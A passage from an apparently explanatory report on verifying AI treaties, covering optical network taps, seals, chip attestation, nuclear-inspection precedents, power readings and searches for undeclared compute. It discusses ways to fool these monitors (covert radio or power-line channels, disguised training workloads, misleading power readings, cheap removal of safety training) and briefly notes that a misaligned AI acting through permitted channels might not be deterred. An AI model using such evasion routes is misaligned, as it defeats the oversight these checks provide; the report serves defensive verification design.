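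| A reply came from the committed model | Attestation, or FlashProve for short requests to a suitable model | FlashProve covers only a whole-number version |

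## Checking that the records come from the real machines

A record can pass every check described so far and still leave out part of what the chips did. Suppose the example developer declares that its chips reach 40% of their peak speed but has secretly raised this to 50%. It finishes each week's declared training in four-fifths of the time and uses the rest for a secret run. The licences are valid, the checkpoints arrive on schedule, and every rerun reproduces the recorded weights. After 145 days the secret run has used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4's training used.

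Hashes and reruns don't show which machines did the work or what else those machines did. Shavit's snapshots might reveal the secret run, but they rely on firmware inside the chips, which a rival state has little reason to trust. The alternative is to monitor the cables that enter the building, the machines inside and the power they draw.

### Cankaya's optical splitters

For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked shipments in Utah. *If you can't trust, then verify* uses this arrangement to explain a similar design for data centres by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The design, a working draft from June 2026, assumes two rival states with first-rate hackers and no chip that both trust.

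The check relies on passive optical splitters. Data centres send most traffic that travels more than a few metres as light through glass fibre. A splitter is made of two fibres whose glass cores are fused so that some of the light goes down each. It has no electronics for anyone to reprogram, and inspectors can check it under a microscope.

1. The developer puts its chips inside a boundary. All their communication with the outside passes through fibres fitted with splitters.
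2. Each splitter sends one copy of the traffic to its destination and another to the regulator's tap, a simple device in the building that runs no software. The developer keeps its own copy.
3. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. It leaves out the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message.
4. Another splitter shows the developer everything the tap sends. The developer hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results agree.
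5. The hashes then pass through the developer's relay, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back, and forwards it in batches. This removes any message hidden in the light's brightness or timing. A further splitter lets the regulator's device confirm that the relay changed nothing.
6. Both sides store the hashes. The developer also writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of traffic contained.
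7. Later the regulator picks hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed audit room at the site, over a link that carries light in only one direction.
8. The room contains at least three separate sets of computers: one that the developer trusts, one that the regulator trusts and one from a third party. Each receives the same files, checks the hashes and repeats the computation. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

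The regulator uses its own tap to produce the hashes, so that it knows they are genuine, and the developer uses its own computers to check every bit that goes out for leaked secrets. Because each side relies on its own chips, the two have to agree only about simple optical parts.

This is a big advantage over designs that need a jointly trusted chip. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuit for an inspector to find.

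The regulator's computer in the audit room could still leak information one bit at a time by deliberately giving wrong answers, so the parties have to agree beforehand how many wrong answers they will tolerate.

### Fitting the taps to a training run

The design works best for finished models, because their prompts and replies constantly cross the boundary. A training run can go on for weeks with little traffic to the outside. In the example, the 16.7 trillion tokens of text come to about 67 terabytes, or 43 megabits a second over 145 days, which a household broadband connection could carry. Traffic between the chips is far heavier, up to eight million gigabits a second if each chip has a 400-gigabit link.

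The best place for a tap is probably between the chips and the storage system. Saving a 14-terabyte checkpoint every 21 minutes averages 90 gigabits a second, and *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the kind of hardware stock exchanges use can handle 800 gigabits a second on one link. With a tap there, the regulator could hash each checkpoint as it left the chips instead of accepting the developer's hash. If the secret run in the opening example also saved its checkpoints to that storage system, the developer would have no declared files to explain the extra traffic.

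Cankaya estimates that tapping a data centre's external links would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost, and tapping its internal links about 0.2–1.5%. For a $1 billion site, that means less than $100,000 for the external links and $2–15 million for the internal ones. Some short internal links use copper cables, whose signals a splitter can't divide. Tapping those would take at least a year of preparation and help from the network equipment makers.

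A developer might also bypass the fibre with radio signals or pulses on the power lines. Cankaya would use shielding, filters and jamming to keep hidden traffic below kilobits per second, because reducing it to zero is much harder. At one kilobit a second, sending out the example's checkpoint would take about 3,500 years. But the same channel could carry roughly 30 tokens of text a second, enough for a hidden model to answer questions. So the defence is much better at stopping a developer from moving a secret model out than from using it on site.

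A secret run could also keep its data and checkpoints on disks inside the servers, where they would never cross a tap. To rule this out, the regulator can fill all the spare memory with random data and demand random pieces of it back within a deadline. For a group of a few hundred chips, this takes tens of minutes, or hours if it includes the disks, which is acceptable during an occasional inspection but too slow for constant use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a related problem, in which a developer declares chips for running models but secretly uses them for training. It describes three measures, one of which is wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author is confident that any one of the three, if achieved, would slow such training substantially, but knows of no prototype that achieves any of them.

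### Objections and replies

When Cankaya posted the draft on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the design would rule out training across several data centres, since nobody could be sure where the data passing between them went. The reader suggested monitoring every site and requiring the hashes of data leaving one to match the hashes of data entering the next. Cankaya conceded that these links carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure, but expected larger clusters to make such training unnecessary. If a developer insisted on it, the regulator could sample the fibres at random without the developer knowing which one it was observing.

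Google trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, and the shortage of power at single sites has since given developers more reason to do the same. Treating multi-site training as unusual therefore seems optimistic.

Another reader argued that exact reruns would require freezing every piece of software on the cluster, and that this burden would drive serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that running finished models already normally gives repeatable results, and had tested this on different hardware. The reader accepted the point for finished models but not for training. Elsewhere in the discussion, Cankaya advised starting with finished models and relying on audits of them until training checks are ready. That order is reasonable for a treaty on the use of AI, but it leaves the authorisation of training runs until last.

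The objection about false alarms is harder to answer. Part of the design uses AI programs to check whether traffic breaks the rules, and these programs will sometimes flag an honest developer. If they check 10,000 items a day and wrongly flag one in 1,000, the regulator receives about ten false alarms a day, give or take three. Two more alarms caused by a cheater will hardly stand out, and the regulator may get used to dismissing them all. Apart from the agreed series of investigations, the draft proposes only to test the system and learn its typical false alarms. By early September 2026, Cankaya had not answered the reader who argued that this leaves the problem unsolved.

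This should be less of a problem for training runs than for chatbots, because most of the rules concern chip-hours, file hashes and reruns, which need little judgement. It would be just as much of a problem for rules about the content of the training data.

Another reader pointed out that fear of getting caught may deter a government but not a misaligned AI system acting through permitted channels. Cankaya also agreed that the design needs a trustworthy way to track chips, because taps can't monitor undeclared sites.

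### Seals, serial numbers and locks

A tap is useless if someone secretly moves its cable. A seal can show that this has happened, though it can't prevent it. The parties could seal the splitters, the taps, the audit room and every unused network port. Sealing all the servers would be less practical, because technicians in a cluster of 20,000 chips constantly have to open machines.

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory under Roger Johnston studied more than 200 kinds of seal and found that people with simple tools could defeat all of them quickly. Cankaya therefore treats seals as only one layer of protection and also requires cameras, sensors or guards. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking the chips' signed reports to tamper-evident cameras and access logs. If a chip stopped reporting for ten minutes, an auditor could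 then check who was near it at the time.

To check that the declared chips are still there, an inspector picks chips at random, reads the serial numbers on their labels, and has each chip sign a fresh random number with its built-in key. The signature is needed because anyone can print a new label. If the developer has replaced 5% of the example's chips with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere, checking 59 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy.

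A machine with genuine chips may still contain a hidden radio or an extra disk, so the inspectors also have to open some machines. They can photograph and X-ray a server without harming it, but a full examination may destroy the chips, at a cost of $320,000 for a server with eight chips. Splitters are cheap enough that the inspectors can replace them on the spot and take the originals to a laboratory.

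A dual lock, like a joint signature, requires both sides to act. The tap's cabinet has two locks and each side holds one key, so nobody can open it alone without breaking something. American and Soviet inspectors similarly protected stored equipment in rooms that opened only when both sides were present. The parties need an exception for fires, such as a door that anyone can force open but that sets off an alarm for both sides. They also have to decide who supplies the electricity, because a developer that controls the power can switch off the regulator's tap. Cankaya lists secure installation and power supply among the open questions.

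### How nuclear inspectors do it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals to find out whether anyone has opened a container of nuclear material between inspections. Its traditional seal is a metal cap about the size of a coin, which encloses the joined ends of a wire. Staff photograph a unique pattern of marks inside the cap before they issue it. An inspector later cuts the wire, fits a new seal and sends the old one to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. Another type of seal sends pulses of light through a loop of fibre and records every opening. It would suit a data centre better, because a technician could make an urgent repair and account for it afterwards.

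At many European plants the IAEA shares cameras and detectors with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Neither could rely on a shared instrument if the other, or the plant's operator, could alter its readings. Each instrument therefore sits in a case that reveals tampering, and it digitally signs each image or measurement close to the sensor, before the signal reaches a cable that someone could cut into. Both organisations receive the same signed data and check the signatures on their own computers.

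A signature proves only that the data came from the instrument. A camera will sign a picture of a photograph held in front of its lens, so inspectors also have to check what the instrument is measuring. They can test a radiation detector with a radioactive source of known strength. For a network tap, they can send a known file through the fibre and check that the tap produces the expected hashes.

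Inspectors sometimes want a copy of the signal from an instrument that the operator owns. Sandia National Laboratories and Euratom developed a device that splits off this copy and signs it, and tried it at a British fuel plant. This is the closest nuclear precedent for Cankaya's taps, although a fuel plant's instruments produce far less data than a training cluster.

The IAEA's experience in Iran shows the risk of leaving the full record with the inspected side. From February 2021 Iran let the agency's cameras keep recording but held the recordings itself, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed, and the agency later reported that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. Hashes would have stopped Iran from editing the recordings, but not from withholding them. A regulator that controls weekly licences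 has more leverage, because it can refuse the next licence until the developer gives it access to the files.

### Power and network readings

Inspectors can already roughly check the declared compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and use among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon.

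The example's 20,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts at full power, and roughly twice that with the servers, network and cooling. If the site's meter shows 50 megawatts, the developer is running something it hasn't declared. If the reading stays at 28 megawatts after the declared end date, the chips are still working. The electricity company's bills provide a second reading that is harder for the developer to alter.

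But a thousand extra chips would add only 1.4 megawatts, and a change in the weather could hide that by changing how much power the cooling uses. Power readings also can't distinguish the declared model from another of the same size. They probably wouldn't reveal the secret run in the opening example, since the chips were supposed to be busy all day. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* showed in tests that a developer can also design a workload to produce misleading power readings.

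Network traffic can also help distinguish training from inference, which is when a model answers users' questions. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, which produces regular bursts of traffic, whereas the pattern during inference is less regular. Cankaya mentions a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI program used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to tell training from inference and estimate the model's size.

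A developer can make this pattern harder to see, too. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes training methods in which groups of chips work separately for many steps and exchange results only occasionally. Reinforcement learning also looks a lot like ordinary use, because the model spends much of its time producing text. Such readings are best used to decide where to look. One reader of Cankaya's draft recommended using a cheap monitor this way, to report "potentially training" and trigger an inspection, and said it could be available years before anyone can identify each computation.

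### What exists so far

Nobody has built the whole system, but many of its parts exist. The table follows Cankaya's account.

| Part | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Fibre splitters and traffic recorders | On sale; the German stock exchange operator installed 60 recording devices in Frankfurt |
| Hashing traffic at full speed on simple chips | Research largely complete, but no known product |
| A device that strips hidden messages from traffic | A Rice University prototype on a programmable switch; none in fixed circuits |
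| A sealed computer that releases only an agreed verdict | CIVET and TRIS, two systems for inspecting nuclear warheads |
| Filling memory to show that it holds nothing else | Early experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design |
| Telling neighbouring servers' memory apart by response time | No known demonstration over a network |
| The complete audit room, with rival computers checking one another | Design only |

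Companies use commercial traffic recorders to monitor their own networks, and they have no reason to falsify what the recorders capture. The recorders' reliability in that setting is weak evidence that they would withstand a government that owns the building. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, but a trial against a hostile team should come first.

### Inspecting one site

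*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that human inspections could start immediately if the inspectors had access to the data centres. A visit to the example site might go as follows.

1. The developer sends an up-to-date list of chips, a cable plan and a log of repairs. Both sides then combine random numbers to choose what the inspectors will examine.
2. On arrival, both teams walk round the building and compare every cable that leaves it with the plan.
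3. They photograph the seals and locks before anyone opens them, and compare them with the photographs from the last visit.
4. They read the power meters and compare the totals with the declared chip-hours.
5. They check the serial numbers and signatures of 59 chips.
6. They send a known file past each tap and confirm that both sides get the same hash.
7. They replace one splitter and open two or three servers. Anything they remove travels in a box with both sides' seals.
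8. The regulator chooses recent hashes, and the developer has to produce the matching files in the audit room. Until such a room exists, the inspectors can check only that the developer still has the files.
9. They interview technicians about repairs and unusual work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares this to inspections of banks and nuclear plants, and would have inspectors work alongside the staff.
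10. Both teams fit new seals and sign one report, which includes anything they disagree about.

Each side should leave with enough evidence to contest the other's account without its cooperation.

| Subject | Regulator's record | Developer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and locks | The old seals, and photographs of the new ones | The same photographs |
| Chips | Serial numbers and signed replies | The same list, and a note of every machine the inspectors touched |
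| Traffic | Hashes and the results of the checks | The same hashes and results, and the files behind them |
| Power | Totals for the period | The same totals, and the detailed readings |
| Removed parts | A receipt, and the laboratory's findings | A receipt, and the same findings |
| The visit as a whole | A report with both signatures | An identical copy |

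## What a match proves and what it leaves open

Suppose the inspection of the example site goes perfectly. The signatures on the declaration are valid, the developer's files hash to the regulator's commitments, and every rerun reproduces the recorded weights.

The valid signatures show that someone used each of the required keys to sign this exact declaration. The matching hashes show that the developer hasn't changed the opened files since it committed to them. The reruns show that, in the segments checked, the recorded data and code produce the recorded weights. Together, these checks stop the developer from rewriting its plan or its record once it knows how the model turned out. They leave five questions open.

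| Open question | How everything could match anyway | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Was the record true when the developer made it? | The developer committed to a false log or test score | Readings the developer doesn't control, such as network taps and the electricity company's bills |
| Were the signers willing and informed? | An official signed under threat, or read a misleading summary | Private interviews with the signers, and a short period in which they can withdraw |
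| Did the declared chips carry out the declared run? | A rerun shows what the recorded training produces, but not which machines did it | Hashes that taps or the chips themselves made during the run, and inspections |
| Did any other run take place? | Every item compared concerns the declared run | An account of all the developer's chip-hours, and a search for undeclared chips |
| Is the model safe? | The developer trained a dangerous model exactly as declared | Independent tests of the committed checkpoint, and limits on its use |

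The last question is the hardest to answer by gathering more evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists three difficulties in evaluating a rival's model: making sure it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. Commitments help with the first, because the regulator can insist on testing a committed checkpoint. The second is becoming easier, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Signatures and hashes don't help with the third, because the science of evaluating models is still young and a model that passes every agreed test may be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test for.

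### How far a match lowers the risk

An invented example shows how much the gaps matter. Suppose 2,000 developers each complete a declared run and 10% of them cheat. Half of the cheaters alter the declared run, for example by adding banned data, and only 5% of them still get a match. The other half carry out the declared run honestly but also train a second, undeclared model. Their records match 99% of the time, the same rate as honest developers' records, because only technical faults cause mismatches in either group.

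| Developers | Total | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,800 | 1,782 | 18 |
| Cheat inside the declared run | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Cheat in an undeclared run | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,886 | 114 |

Of the 1,886 developers with a match, 104 cheated. In terms of probabilities,

chance of cheating after a match = (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.99) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 5.5%.

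The match has only roughly halved the risk that the developer cheated, and 95% of the remaining risk comes from undeclared runs. The chance that the developer cheated inside the declared run has fallen from 5% to 0.3%. The chance that it has an undeclared run has risen slightly, from 5% to 5.2%, because the checks mainly rule out developers that cheated inside the declared run. A mismatch is much more informative, since 83% of mismatches come from developers that altered the declared run.

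More checking of the same kind barely helps. Even if the reruns caught every alteration, 5.3% of developers with a match would still be cheating. Twenty weekly matches in a row wouldn't help much either, because an undeclared run doesn't affect any of them. A search that found half of the undeclared runs, without false alarms, would reduce the risk to 3.0%, and one that found 90% would reduce it to 0.8%.

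Real cheats would also adapt to the checks. If all of them switched to undeclared runs, their declared runs would match as often as those of honest developers, and a match would leave the risk at 10%. The checks would still make cheating more expensive, because each cheat would need chips, electricity and staff that the regulator didn't know about.

### Six ways to look for undeclared computing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a regulator has to check:

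- the developer's account of each declared use is accurate
- the declared models, data and code comply with the rules
- the declared chips did no other large piece of work
- no large group of undeclared chips exists, whether in one place or scattered across many

A match mainly supports the first claim. A careful cheat would breach whichever claim the regulator is worst at checking, so the scheme is about as good as its weakest check. If the regulator has a 95% chance of detecting a breach of each of the first three claims but only a 20% chance for the fourth, a cheat who knows this has about a 20% chance of being caught. This rule of thumb ignores small breaches of several claims that add up to a large one.

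Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer, once fully developed, is meant to cover all four claims by itself, so that the others serve as backups.

| Layer | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The fullest view of what the chips compute | Relies on chip makers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Compares the traffic between chips with the declared work | Tapping every link would require redesigned hardware |
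| Power meters and similar sensors, with sampled reruns | Estimates the total work done, and can be added to existing chips | Margins of error that could hide a smaller run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations deliberately and in confidence | Depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers may reveal a violation | Depends on how well people lie |
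| National intelligence | Can work without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first three layers need years of development, while the other three need little new technology and could start much sooner. These later three also strengthen the technical layers, because tampering with chips or taps requires people who might reveal it.

Large projects involve many such people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A government would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower. They will fall further as AI systems take over engineering work. The three layers may fail together,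 because someone too frightened to use a whistleblower programme will probably also lie in an interview.

### Accounting for the known chips

For chips that the regulator knows about, the best remedy is to account for all of their time. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could use this method to prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would verify every workload on its chips, show that none contributed to training such a model, and show that the workloads and idle time add up to the chips' full capacity.

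Small errors in this total could hide a large run. If the example developer owns 100,000 chips, those chips provide 348 million chip-hours over the 145 days. An error of 5% would leave 17 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total also depends on an estimate of how fast the chips could have done the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems that still need research.

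### Finding chips that nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. It also argues that as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable before the other two tasks do. A regulator can always cut the power to a facility it knows about, and few factories can make advanced chips, but a small data centre is hard to find because it looks like many other buildings.

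According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The example run needs only 20,000 chips, or 0.4% of those 4.5 million. Epoch was looking only for large facilities, so a comprehensive search should find more.

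Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, so they would detect the 28-megawatt example site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. Smaller data centres are much more numerous and offer fewer clues. That report therefore recommends concentrating on chips more than buildings, and it warns that monitoring may have to include sites with as few as 5,000 chips, because several of them could share a training run.

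If the parties track every new chip from the factory onwards, they have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Tracking is urgent because every year without it adds to the chips that inspectors will later have to find.

A state might also put a data centre somewhere unusual, such as underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether underwater sites could be detected, and that it was unclear whether they could be built large enough for a frontier run. Baker and colleagues think such a project might be discovered through its contractors, because few companies have built data centres underwater.

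### Large runs split into small ones

A developer that rents its chips might try to hide a large run by splitting it into pieces that each fall below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank transaction to avoid a reporting limit. The pieces might run one after another, run at the same time with different providers, or be disguised as other work.

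Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier run
- providers record each job's size, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code
- providers know who their customers are
- providers report large jobs to one another or to a regulator
- a developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a slower run would produce an outdated one

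The detection method then works as follows.

1. The provider compares each job with three limits: its total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between its machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training".
2. For each customer, software adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up flagged jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data, and then combines both kinds.
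4. If the combined total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, an inspector looks into it.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, so that the software can still count pieces a hundredth the size of the threshold. Training to 10^26 in three years takes about 10^18 operations a second, the useful output of roughly 2,600 of the example's chips. A customer using more than that would attract attention long before reaching the total.

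"Split-Custody Verification for Authorising Large AI Training Runs" argues that customers can't defeat the method by disguising a training job, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the computation and communication that training needs. The method will flag some innocent customers, which the paper considers acceptable because few companies can afford jobs of this size.

Seferis and Fist support this with reasoning and did not test it on real jobs. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers trying to deceive it, and its accuracy falls when the training is spread across providers.

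The assumption about sharing reports is the most demanding, because it requires governments and competing companies to cooperate. Seferis and Fist say providers have only partly put such sharing into practice. The method also examines one customer at a time, so it depends on identity checks good enough to recognise related companies. It doesn't cover developers that own their data centres, unless they have to submit the same records.

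Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if the pieces of a run could train almost independently, exchanging very little data. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but used only four servers with eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters. They think even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic at the frontier. Ansari notes that start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest of these is still a hundredth the size of the example model, so the method isn't obsolete, but regulators shouldn't rely on it for long without retesting it.

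### What a compute threshold misses

Even a complete list of large training runs would leave out some dangerous models, because a model can become more capable without a large run of its own. Ansari summarises four ways this can happen, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger one, add parameters to a model after its first training, or spend more computation each time it uses the model.

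A small training run can produce a capable model through distillation, the most familiar way to transfer abilities between models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that copy the reasoning abilities of closed models at low cost. A regulator might see that a small run matched its declaration in every respect and wrongly conclude that the resulting model had only modest abilities.

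A match applies only to a particular checkpoint. The developer, or anyone else with the weights, can fine-tune the model afterwards using a tiny fraction of the original compute. Seferis and Fist cite research in which safety training was removed from an open-weight model at low cost. The original checkpoint's safety test results would no longer apply to the altered model.

Computation at the time of use isn't training, so it doesn't count towards the training budget. A trillion-parameter model performs about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it writes, so a direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15. If the model first writes a million tokens of reasoning, it uses about 1,000 times as much computation and may solve problems that it couldn't solve by answering directly.

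Better training methods also weaken the threshold. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. About 740 of the example's chips could do that in 145 days, drawing roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Lowering the threshold every year would keep such runs subject to the rules, but it would also bring in many more developers and require inspectors to search for ever smaller sites.

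The regulator can close part of the gap by examining the model as well as the run. The declaration should already name any parent or teacher model, and the regulator can require new tests after substantial fine-tuning. It should also test the model with as much computation per question as the developer will allow its customers. These steps help with declared models, but not with models altered in secret.

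Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading. They suggest using verification to understand the newest models early, so that governments can prepare defences before other developers catch up. They also consider limits on chip production, which would give governments more time but have major drawbacks. A compute threshold is more useful for helping governments prepare than as a permanent boundary between safe and dangerous models.

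### Daley's objection: more assurance, more secrets

Closing these gaps means giving the regulator more information, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a compute threshold. To check compliance, each state would want to know how many chips the other has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same facts would reveal how quickly the other state could mobilise its computing for a crisis, and which sites support national security work.

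Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can worsen the problem by extracting more secrets from the same data, including data the rival stored years earlier.

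Zero-knowledge proofs and sealed audit rooms answer part of this objection, and Daley accepts that a well-specified proof can limit what it reveals. He is more worried about what a long series of narrow reports reveals. In the example run, a regulator that receives a commitment every 21 minutes can see each interruption and judge how reliable the cluster is, without seeing any of the model's weights. Sending the commitments in weekly batches would hide most interruptions, but it would also delay any warning.

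These methods help least with undeclared runs, because a proof about the declared run gives no evidence about a hidden site. To look for one, the regulator needs chip counts, power readings, interviews and visits, the sources most likely to expose a state's computing strength. Undeclared runs made up 95% of the remaining risk in the probability example, so Daley's objection is strongest where the regulator most needs more evidence.

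Some evidence suggests that the cycle can be broken. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though the lists could have been used for targeting. They also consider the ownership and location of chips less sensitive than weights and algorithms. Daley argues mainly from arms-control history and doesn't measure how much any AI monitoring system would reveal. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it remains conjecture whether a whole monitoring system could do the same against a state.

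No technical method can settle how much risk is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much of that uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

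The parties to an AI agreement would face a similar choice. One government might accept a 5.5% chance that a developer with a match had cheated, while another insisted on 0.8%, and opponents could treat any remaining chance as proof that the agreement couldn't work. Daley recommends joint tests before negotiating positions become fixed, with agreed assumptions about the cheat, independent replication, and published margins of error. The two sides could then agree which test results would justify more access, so that a government asking for another inspection would have to point to a measured weakness in the existing checks.
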